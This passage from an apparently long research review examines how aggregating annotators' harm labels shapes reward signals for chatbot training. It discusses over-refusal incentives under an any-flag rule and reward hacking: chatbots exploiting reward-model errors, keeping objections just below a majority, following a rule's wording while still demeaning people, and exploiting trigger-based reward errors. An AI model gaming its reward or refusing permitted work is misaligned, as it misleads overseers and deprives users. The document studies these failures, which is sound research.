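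The comparison can't show what the controversial class contributed, because the hybrid reward adds a helpfulness score and a penalty for refusing, and the team doesn't state whether it treats controversial answers as unsafe. If controversial answers count as unsafe, they score at most −10, and the model earns more by refusing. If they don't, a controversial answer that scores above −5 for helpfulness earns more than any refusal. To isolate the class's effect, the team would need to train two models with the guard-only reward, varying only whether controversial answers earn 1 or 0.

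### Rewarding answers to sensitive prompts

In *Mitigating the Safety-Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) include harmless requests in training and reward the chatbot for answering them. The chatbot also decides whether to look up written safety rules before it answers. A safe reply to a harmful prompt earns 1.5 points. On "sensitive" prompts, which look risky but are harmless, a safe reply earns 0.5 points and complying earns 1 more. A refusal on these prompts therefore earns 0.5 points and a safe answer earns 1.5, whereas the Qwen team's guard-only reward gave both the same score.

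For the 4-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning cut the average refusal rate on five sets of harmless prompts from 16.3% to 6.0%, while the safety rate rose from 96.0% to 98.9%. Most of the drop in refusals came from OR-Bench-Hard, which is from the same benchmark family as the training prompts. Refusals on that set fell from 47.2% to 6.0%, while the average on the other four fell from 8.6% to 6.0%.

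The result supports the idea that a guard's verdict needn't lead to blanket refusal if the model is also rewarded for answering. It offers less evidence about contested items, because the reward depends on each prompt already being sorted as harmful or sensitive. If raters split over a prompt, that sorting is an aggregated label, and it determines whether an answer gets a bonus. Wang and colleagues used Qwen3Guard both to give rewards and to judge the results, so any Qwen3Guard error the model learned to exploit would look like success.

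In *IntentionReasoner*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a guard model with two borderline classes between harmless and harmful. The model rewrites borderline requests to remove possible harm and rejects only those it classifies as completely harmful. Its reward discourages rejection by giving half a point for labeling a completely harmful request borderline but nothing for labeling a borderline harmful request completely harmful. The labels again came from language models.

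Shen and colleagues reported an over-refusal rate of 0.0% for the two larger versions, but they counted only outright rejections of harmless requests. If the guard turned a harmless question into a different one, the user would get the wrong answer and the rate would stay at zero. By contrast, every harmless request that the ordinary guard models in the comparison labelled harmful counted against them.

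### What each rule makes profitable

None of these experiments varied the aggregation rule, so what follows is inference from the formulas in earlier sections.

Majority labels raise concern because the classifier is overconfident on contested items, as it was on HateXplain. The formula for five-rater majorities gives a more specific reason. When p, the share of raters who would flag a text, is near 0.5, the score changes almost twice as fast as p does, so misjudging p by 0.05 shifts the score by about 0.09. Near p = 0.1, the same mistake shifts the score by only about 0.01. Majority labels therefore enlarge the classifier's errors on contested items, where a chatbot can exploit them, and shrink its errors on clear ones.

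Majority-vote labels also concentrate the reward around the point where half the raters object. If a chatbot rewords a reply so that 40% of raters object instead of 60%, its harm score falls by 0.37, compared with 0.2 under mean labels. Reducing objections from 20% to 10% lowers the score by only 0.05, compared with 0.1 under mean labels. The chatbot therefore has the most to gain from bringing objections just below half, and little incentive to reduce them further.

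Some experimental evidence supports graded labels. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found that reward models trained on graded preferences made far fewer large-margin errors than those trained on plain wins and losses, and suggests that this would make them safer to optimize against. But graded preferences record how strongly a rater prefers one reply, not how many raters object.

With mean labels, a reply loses 0.1 points if one more rater in ten objects to it, so a helpfulness gain of more than 0.1 outweighs that objection. A difference this small can change a model's behavior. When Wang and colleagues deducted 0.1 points for looking up safety rules on sensitive prompts, where the maximum reward was 1.5, the model stopped looking them up entirely within 50 steps. They trained without a KL penalty, which would have softened the effect. A small but consistent helpfulness bonus could likewise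 lead a chatbot to include a small amount of contested harm in nearly every reply.

The any-flag rule encourages refusals. Suppose 5% of raters would flag an ordinary answer and 1% would flag a refusal. With mean labels, the refusal's advantage is 0.04 points. With the any-flag rule and five raters, it is 0.18, because at least one of five raters is much more likely to object than a single rater is. At a β of 0.1, training would multiply the odds of refusing by about 1.5 under mean labels and by about 6 under the any-flag rule. A helpfulness reward of 0.2 for answering would cancel either advantage, so the problem is most serious when the reward measures only harm.

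### Experiments with wrong labels

Researchers have tested how well training works when some rewards are wrong, mostly in mathematics and programming, where correct answers exist. Gupta and Joshi distinguish random errors, which are unrelated to the model's answer, from systematic errors, which depend on some property of the answer.

Random errors mostly slow learning. Like a labelling model's random errors, they narrow the gap between the average scores of harmless and harmful replies, usually without changing which average is higher.

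In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi summarize, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still scored 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without reward errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, so tolerance for reward errors depends on the model.

Systematic errors can do far more damage. Egashira and colleagues gave full reward to wrong answers that contained a trigger. When the trigger was the word "python", accuracy on arithmetic tasks ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for clean training. When it was the opening word "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The model did not exploit a trigger that earned the reward only half the time.

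Two papers from 2026 appear to disagree about how much label error reinforcement learning can tolerate. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) introduced errors into the results of programming tests and redrew them each time a prompt came up. Gupta and Joshi report that reversing the results for whole groups of answers up to 15% of the time lowered scores by less than two points. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found no safe level of wrong labels, with measurable losses at 20 to 30%. It used the model's own wrong answers as the wrong labels, so the errors rewarded what the model already tended to do.

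When a majority vote erases the targeted group's judgements, the resulting errors are probably the damaging kind. Chance affects the majority label of any single remark, and five raters would call comment A harmful 11% of the time. But a classifier trained on many such labels averages out the chance variation and gives every similar remark the same low harm score. From that group's point of view, this error is systematic, and a chatbot can exploit it if it can write such remarks and something else in the reward favours them.

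Studies of label noise in preference data offer limited reassurance about aggregation. Aouad and colleagues repeated their experiment with random preferences, so that 33.6% of the labels differed from the noiseless ones, and gains still grew with the amount of data in much the same way. But all the random choices came from one underlying set of preferences, which more data gradually reveals. If the votes instead come from a pool in which a group is outnumbered, more data reveals the majority's preferences more precisely.

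Some researchers treat disagreement as noise. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) argues that optimization amplifies a reward model's errors, and attributes much of the noise to ambiguous prompts, which attract more disagreement. Cleaning such data would help where the disagreement comes from careless labeling, but it could erase a group's sincere objection before training starts.

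### Ensembles of reward models

Developers can also combine several reward models so that a chatbot can't exploit errors specific to one of them. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that such ensembles reduced over-optimization. Ensembles of separately pretrained models helped more than ensembles whose models differed only in fine-tuning. But some forms of reward hacking persisted because all the models in the ensemble made similar errors.

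More recently, *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reported the same outcome when several language models judged a model's answers to school mathematics problems. The reward rose more smoothly than with a single judge, but late in training it kept rising while accuracy fell.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain the limit with a formula. If J judges make errors of equal size with an average correlation of ρ, averaging them works as well as averaging J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent judges. With a correlation of 0.5, five judges are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, and adding more judges can never raise that number above two. Real judges' errors can be highly correlated. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading models provided about two effective votes.

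Reward models trained on the same majority labels would all lack the same outvoted judgements, so averaging their scores shouldn't recover those judgements. Checking where the models disagree wouldn't reveal that they're missing either. Afrin and Shihab prove this for shared errors in general. If every judge in an ensemble overrates some replies by the same amount, the scores and the differences between them are identical to what they would be if the replies were that much better and the judges were right. Distinguishing the two cases requires information from outside the ensemble.

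New human ratings are one source of such information. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports that retraining reward models on fresh human feedback slows over-optimization, though each round helps less. The fresh ratings would reveal an erased judgement only if the developer examines them by group. If the developer combines them by majority vote again, the new labels can correct the errors that the chatbot exploited, but most remarks like comment A will still be labelled harmless.

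## Alternatives to a single aggregated label

Several methods postpone combining the ratings until after training, or change who takes part. Comments A and B are a hard test for them because raters outside the group concerned flag A too rarely and B too often. The group supplies 20% of the raters. Its members flag A, the demeaning comment, 90% of the time, while other raters flag it 10% of the time. For B, the friendly greeting, the rates are 5% and 70%.

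### One prediction per rater

Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2021), in *Dealing with Disagreements*, gave a BERT classifier a separate head for each rater. Each head learns only from the posts its rater labelled, while the shared layers beneath the heads learn from all posts. They tested this on the Gab Hate Corpus, in which 18 raters labelled 27,665 social media posts, with about three raters per post.

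A majority vote among the 18 heads matched the human majority label with an F1 of 59.5 out of 100, compared with 57.3 for the same network trained on majority labels. The gain came from fewer false alarms. Precision, the share of flagged posts that the human majority also called hateful, rose from 49.5% to 59.0%, while recall, the share of hateful posts caught, fell from 68.8% to 60.0%. Most of the false alarms raised only by the network trained on majority labels contained slurs, names of social groups or similar words, so the heads may reduce overblocking based on word cues. But they also missed more hateful posts, including one approving of Nazis that every human rater had called hateful.

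These scores measure agreement with the human majority, so they don't show whether the method recovers outvoted judgements. Even with perfect heads, a vote among them would discard those judgements. It would label comment A harmless, because 26% of the heads would flag it, and comment B harmful, because 57% would. Averaging the heads reproduces the mean label, the same problem as on HateXplain.

The heads, each of which predicts one rater's labels, are more useful before anyone combines their outputs. A developer who knows which raters belong to the targeted group can look at their heads alone. The spread among heads also tracked human disagreement on the Gab posts better than two standard measures of a classifier's uncertainty, so an operator could send posts on which the heads disagree to a moderator. A vote among heads has a weakness as a reward, because a chatbot needs favorable predictions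 from only about half of them. The heads also share the layers that process the text, so wording that those layers represent poorly could cause errors in every head.

A model with a separate head for each rater needs plenty of labels from each one. In GoEmotions, a set of Reddit posts that 82 raters labelled for emotions, some heads had no positive examples to learn from, and the per-rater model did worse than the ordinary one on four of six emotions. With only the 53 raters who had each supplied more than 1,000 labels, the per-rater model did better on four of the six, though the ranges still overlapped.

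*Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reduces this problem by clustering raters who tend to agree and modelling each cluster instead of each person. It reports better results than majority labels or per-rater models, and its method takes less compute to train than per-rater models. Clustering should preserve the judgement on comment A if the people who recognise the insult also agree on many other posts. If they agree only about that insult, they will probably end up in different clusters. The method also combines the clusters' labels when it makes the final prediction.

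### Choosing a jury

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) has the operator choose explicitly whose judgments determine a label. Its model predicts how each rater in a dataset would rate a new comment. The operator fills the 12 seats on a jury by specifying traits such as gender, race or politics. The system draws 100 juries that fit the specification, averages the predicted ratings within each, and reports the median jury's result. The jury's makeup can vary by topic, and the system can also find the smallest change to it that would reverse a verdict.

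A model can predict each rater's score instead of a single rating per comment. One such model was tested on 107,620 comments that Kumar and colleagues had collected, each with five ratings from 0 to 4. Its predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 on average, compared with 0.90 for a classifier that predicts one rating per comment. For Black raters, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. A version that was given each rater's groups but not their identity had an error of 0.81, so most of the improvement came from learning about individual raters.

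In one of the paper's scenarios, a website reserves four of the 12 seats for the group a news story concerns. On average, 37% of jurors would then flag comment A and 48% would flag comment B, so the jury would narrowly get B right but still get A wrong. With six seats for the group, the jury would be equally likely to get A right or wrong. The group needs seven seats, nearly three times its share of the raters, for most jurors, on average, to judge each comment correctly.

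Gordon and colleagues also asked online moderators to design juries. The 16 juries they could analyse had 2.9 times as many non-white members as the dataset's raters, and changed 13.6% of an ordinary classifier's verdicts on average. Not all of those changes are due to the moderators' choices, because the jury model and the ordinary classifier are different models. A cleaner test would run the jury model twice, once with the moderators' seats and once with seats in proportion to the original raters. The researchers didn't examine whether the changed verdicts suited the people concerned.

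If a jury's score became a reward, a chatbot would learn to please the average juror. If the jury's makeup also depended on the topic, the chatbot would have another way to raise its score. When a keyword triggers the change of jury, an insult that avoids the keyword goes to the default jury, which is more likely to miss it.

### Asking the group a text targets

*When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) describes a system that automatically chooses whose ratings to use. One model predicts which group a text may harm. Another uses people's demographics and their answers to a short survey about life online to predict how they would rate the text. The system reports the predicted ratings of raters who belong to the group that may be harmed. Its error on the group's average rating was 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 0.76 for a model given no information about the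 raters.

With perfect predictions, comment A would score 0.90 and comment B 0.05, which would correct both errors. The method's main weakness is in identifying the group. On 100 hand-labelled comments, the model identified exactly the right groups in 58% and at least partly the right ones in 81%. The group is presumably harder to identify in a veiled insult than in most comments.

Optimization would select for those failures. Suppose the system recognises the target of 81% of remarks like comment A and uses the whole pool's mean label for the rest. Under the earlier assumptions (β of 0.1, a helpfulness bonus of 0.2 and a starting share of 5%), such remarks would fall to 0.7% of the chatbot's replies, compared with 3.4% under mean labels. But the system would have failed to recognise the target in over 99% of those that remained. The benefit is larger for greetings like comment B, which,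 with the same recognition rate and no bonus, would keep a share of about 3%, compared with 0.02% under mean labels.

Fleisig and colleagues propose a more modest use, in which the system flags texts where the targeted group probably disagrees with the majority, and people decide. That puts little optimization pressure on the predictions. They also warn that the approach handles some texts poorly, such as a claim that members of one group hurt another, where both groups have a stake.

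### Training for the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) trains several reward models instead of one. The method assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts that rater's choices, retrains each model on its own raters, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. Raters don't have to state their demographics. At each step of the chatbot's training, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward and adjusts the chatbot to raise that reward.

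In the MaxMin-RLHF tests, GPT-4 simulated the raters. A single reward model predicted a group's preferences with 70% accuracy when two groups were equally large, but only 42% when it was outnumbered ten to one. In the final comparison, GPT-4 judged whether each trained chatbot's answers beat the starting model's. Averaged over three datasets, the outnumbered group's win rate was 45% with a single reward model and 57% with MaxMin-RLHF.

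That comparison overstates the method's benefit. The paper describes the users behind MaxMin-RLHF's reward models as evenly split between two groups, and a single reward model trained on an even split reached 53%. More than half of the improvement may therefore come from balancing the data. The evaluation used only 50 prompts, so the remaining four points could easily be due to chance.

The worst-off group can also change during training, so it isn't always the marginalised group. Suppose 5% of a chatbot's replies are like comment A, 5% are like comment B, and the rest are neutral. Group members are slightly worse off at first, so training reduces remarks like A. Once those are rare, the outsiders who dislike greetings like B become the worst-off group, and training reduces the greetings instead. With β at 0.1 and a reward that measures only harm, training reaches a balance when the group's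 ratings carry 43% of the weight. Remarks like A fall to 0.08% of replies and greetings like B to 0.1%. Mean labels would leave 0.5% and 0.02%, so the method suppresses A more strongly but preserves few of the greetings like B.

Shirali and colleagues raise a deeper objection, which is that choices between replies show how much a person prefers one reply to another, but not how satisfied the person is overall. Suppose group members value an insulting joke at −1 and a plain reply at 0, while outsiders value them at 1 and 0. The worst-off rule picks the plain reply. Adding 5 to both of the members' values changes none of their choices, but now the outsiders are worst off and the rule picks the joke. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted averages of the groups' rewards avoid this problem. The objection is weaker for direct ratings of harm, where a flag rate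 of zero means the same thing for every group, though people may still use a rating scale differently.

### Training on the spread of votes

Some methods keep a single reward model but train it to reflect how divided people are. *Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) sampled ten votes from a language model on each pair of replies and used the split to set a margin, from 0 for a tie to 1 for a unanimous vote. The reward model then has to score the two replies further apart when the votes agree more. On 106 test pairs whose prompts allowed several good answers, the correlation with people's estimates of public preference rose from 0.57 to 0.63. On 25 pairs from HH-RLHF, the dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, it stayed at 0.97.

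The margin affects how far apart the scores are, but the majority's choice still scores higher, so the margin can't rank a harmless joke above an insulting one that most people prefer. Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that their method still aggregates by majority and doesn't settle how to represent minority views.

In 2025, Shirali and colleagues proposed a change to DPO's training objective that gives a partial, approximate correction for the way DPO pools different people's choices. The developer needs to know that the same person made two of the choices, but not who that person is. The researchers conclude that to be accurate without discarding most of the data, a developer has to train individual reward models, despite the cost.

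Keeping every rating did best of the five rules compared under DPO, but it still gives comment A a lower average harm score than comment B.

### Written rules before rating

A developer can also settle disputed cases before anyone rates them. The rules might say that a reclaimed word alone doesn't make a greeting between friends harmful, and explain several examples of veiled insults. Suppose this raises outsiders' flag rate for comment A from 10% to 60% and lowers it for comment B from 70% to 20%, while members' rates stay the same. With these invented numbers, a majority of five raters would label A harmful 78% of the time and B 4% of the time, so ordinary majority voting would usually get both right.

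Rules work here because they give the other raters the group's knowledge, but they can just as easily suppress it. If the rule bans the word in every context, conscientious group members will flag the greeting too. The votes will then be unanimous, and even a dataset that preserves every rating will not show that the members objected. Fazelpour and Fleisher list writing alignment rules among the tasks in which people's views can be expected to diverge, so choosing who writes the rules raises the same questions as choosing the raters.

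Anyone can read a published rule and dispute it, which is harder to do with thousands of votes. But a rule covers only the insults its writers thought of. A chatbot trained to satisfy the rule could write remarks that follow its wording but still demean people, much as the medical model exploited its list of criteria.

### A reward is still one number

Reinforcement learning needs a score for each reply, and DPO needs a winner in each pair of replies. If group members and outsiders disagree about a reply, something has to turn their views into that score or winner. The alternatives to a single label therefore move the aggregation decision to an earlier or later stage, as the table shows for comments A and B.

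| Method | Harm score, A | Harm score, B | What decides the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of per-rater heads | 0.26 | 0.57 | Who the raters were |
| Jury with six of 12 seats for the group | 0.50 | 0.38 | Who allots the seats |
| Ratings from the targeted group only | 0.90 | 0.05 | How the developer defines the group and detects the target |
| Worst-off group, in the example above | 0.44 | 0.42 | How the procedure divides raters, and which texts are common |
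| Written rule, then a majority of five | 0.78 | 0.04 | Who writes the rule |

Separate chatbots for separate users would avoid part of the problem. They suit matters of taste, such as answer length, but not insults, because an insult often demeans someone other than the user. Shirali and colleagues also note that a single model may be preferable where a broadly accepted standard of safety matters more than individual preference.

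Developers can keep a record of dissent even when they need a single decision. Xu, Santosh and Plank compare this to a court, which issues one binding ruling by majority vote and publishes the dissenting opinions. A developer could likewise train on one score and keep each rater's vote and reasons, so that auditors can later see which raters disagreed with the score and why.

### Objections and replies

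When each item has few raters, small groups are often left out. If a group supplies 20% of the raters, 33% of randomly chosen panels of five include no member, and this rises to 90% for a group that supplies 2%. Models such as Gordon and colleagues' can estimate missing ratings from a person's other ratings, which averaged about 20 per person in the dataset they used. Xu, Santosh and Plank recommend recruiting raters by quota and reweighting the results to match the population. Reweighting can't supply missing judgements, and it gives more weight to a careless rating from a group's only member on a panel.

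Estimates for small groups can be unstable. Only 54 of the raters in Gordon and colleagues' test data were Hispanic, male and conservative. Their system does not fill jury seats when the dataset has too few suitable people. Small groups don't always get poor predictions, however. The prediction error of Fleisig and colleagues' model was among the lowest for non-binary raters and among the highest for both transgender raters and liberals, a large group.

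Noise has the greatest effect on rules based on the worst-off group. Suppose nobody sincerely objects to a comment, each rater flags it by mistake 5% of the time, and three people from each of ten groups rate it. There is a 79% chance that at least one group will appear to have a third or more of its members objecting. A developer who acted on the highest group's objection rate would be close to using the any-flag rule.

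When members of targeted groups rate more texts, they have to read more abuse about themselves. If a group supplies 2% of the raters and five raters are chosen at random for each text, a text about the group gets 0.1 ratings from its members on average. Requiring three member ratings per text multiplies their exposure by 30. Developers can limit this by asking members only about texts on which their views probably differ from other people's, and predictions like those of Fleisig and colleagues could help identify these texts.

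Fleisig and colleagues warn that detailed profiles could reveal who a rater is, and that members of a persecuted group may not be safe identifying themselves. Their model predicted individual ratings about as well from three facts as from full demographics: a rater's race, the social media they use, and whether they consider toxic posts a problem. A developer using only these facts would collect less data, but would still need each rater's race.

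**Essentialism.** Fazelpour and Fleisher point out that group members disagree with each other and that membership alone doesn't make someone's view well informed. Modelling individuals, as Gordon and colleagues do, at least keeps disagreement within a group visible. Fazelpour and Fleisher also suggest having people exchange reasons as well as verdicts. For comment A, a member's explanation of the insult could persuade outsiders, which an extra vote can't do, and it would matter less whether that member was typical.

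Setting a jury's weights explicitly gives power to whoever chooses them. Gordon and colleagues concede that an operator could exclude a relevant group or seat racist jurors, and that a platform could blame the jury for decisions that are its own responsibility. They recommend publishing the jury's composition so that people can challenge it. One defence of explicit weights is that ordinary datasets have weights too, set by whoever happened to sign up as annotators. Gordon and colleagues calculate that the implicit jury in their own dataset was 74% white. That is a good argument for disclosure, but it doesn't show that an operator will choose better weights, and an operator can abuse a deliberate choice more easily than an accidental one.

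### When majority labels are the better choice

When raters judge whether a post reveals a private person's home address, and a written rule explains what counts, most disagreements will be oversights. If each rater wrongly flags a harmless post 5% of the time, a majority of three raters chosen from a particular group will wrongly flag it 0.7% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for a majority of any five raters. Replacing the five-rater panel with the group-specific one would therefore add errors without protecting anyone.

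Majority labels are also cheap, require no personal information about raters, and leave the operator no weights to manipulate after the vote. These are advantages when the rule has wide support and checking the votes by rater group shows no consistent pattern in who dissents.

Fazelpour and Fleisher caution that dissent can be informative even on factual questions. For example, a dissenting rater might recognise a local landmark that gives the address away. A developer who keeps the individual votes alongside the majority label could find such cases later. HelpSteer2 was originally published with only average scores, but the individual ratings have since been released.
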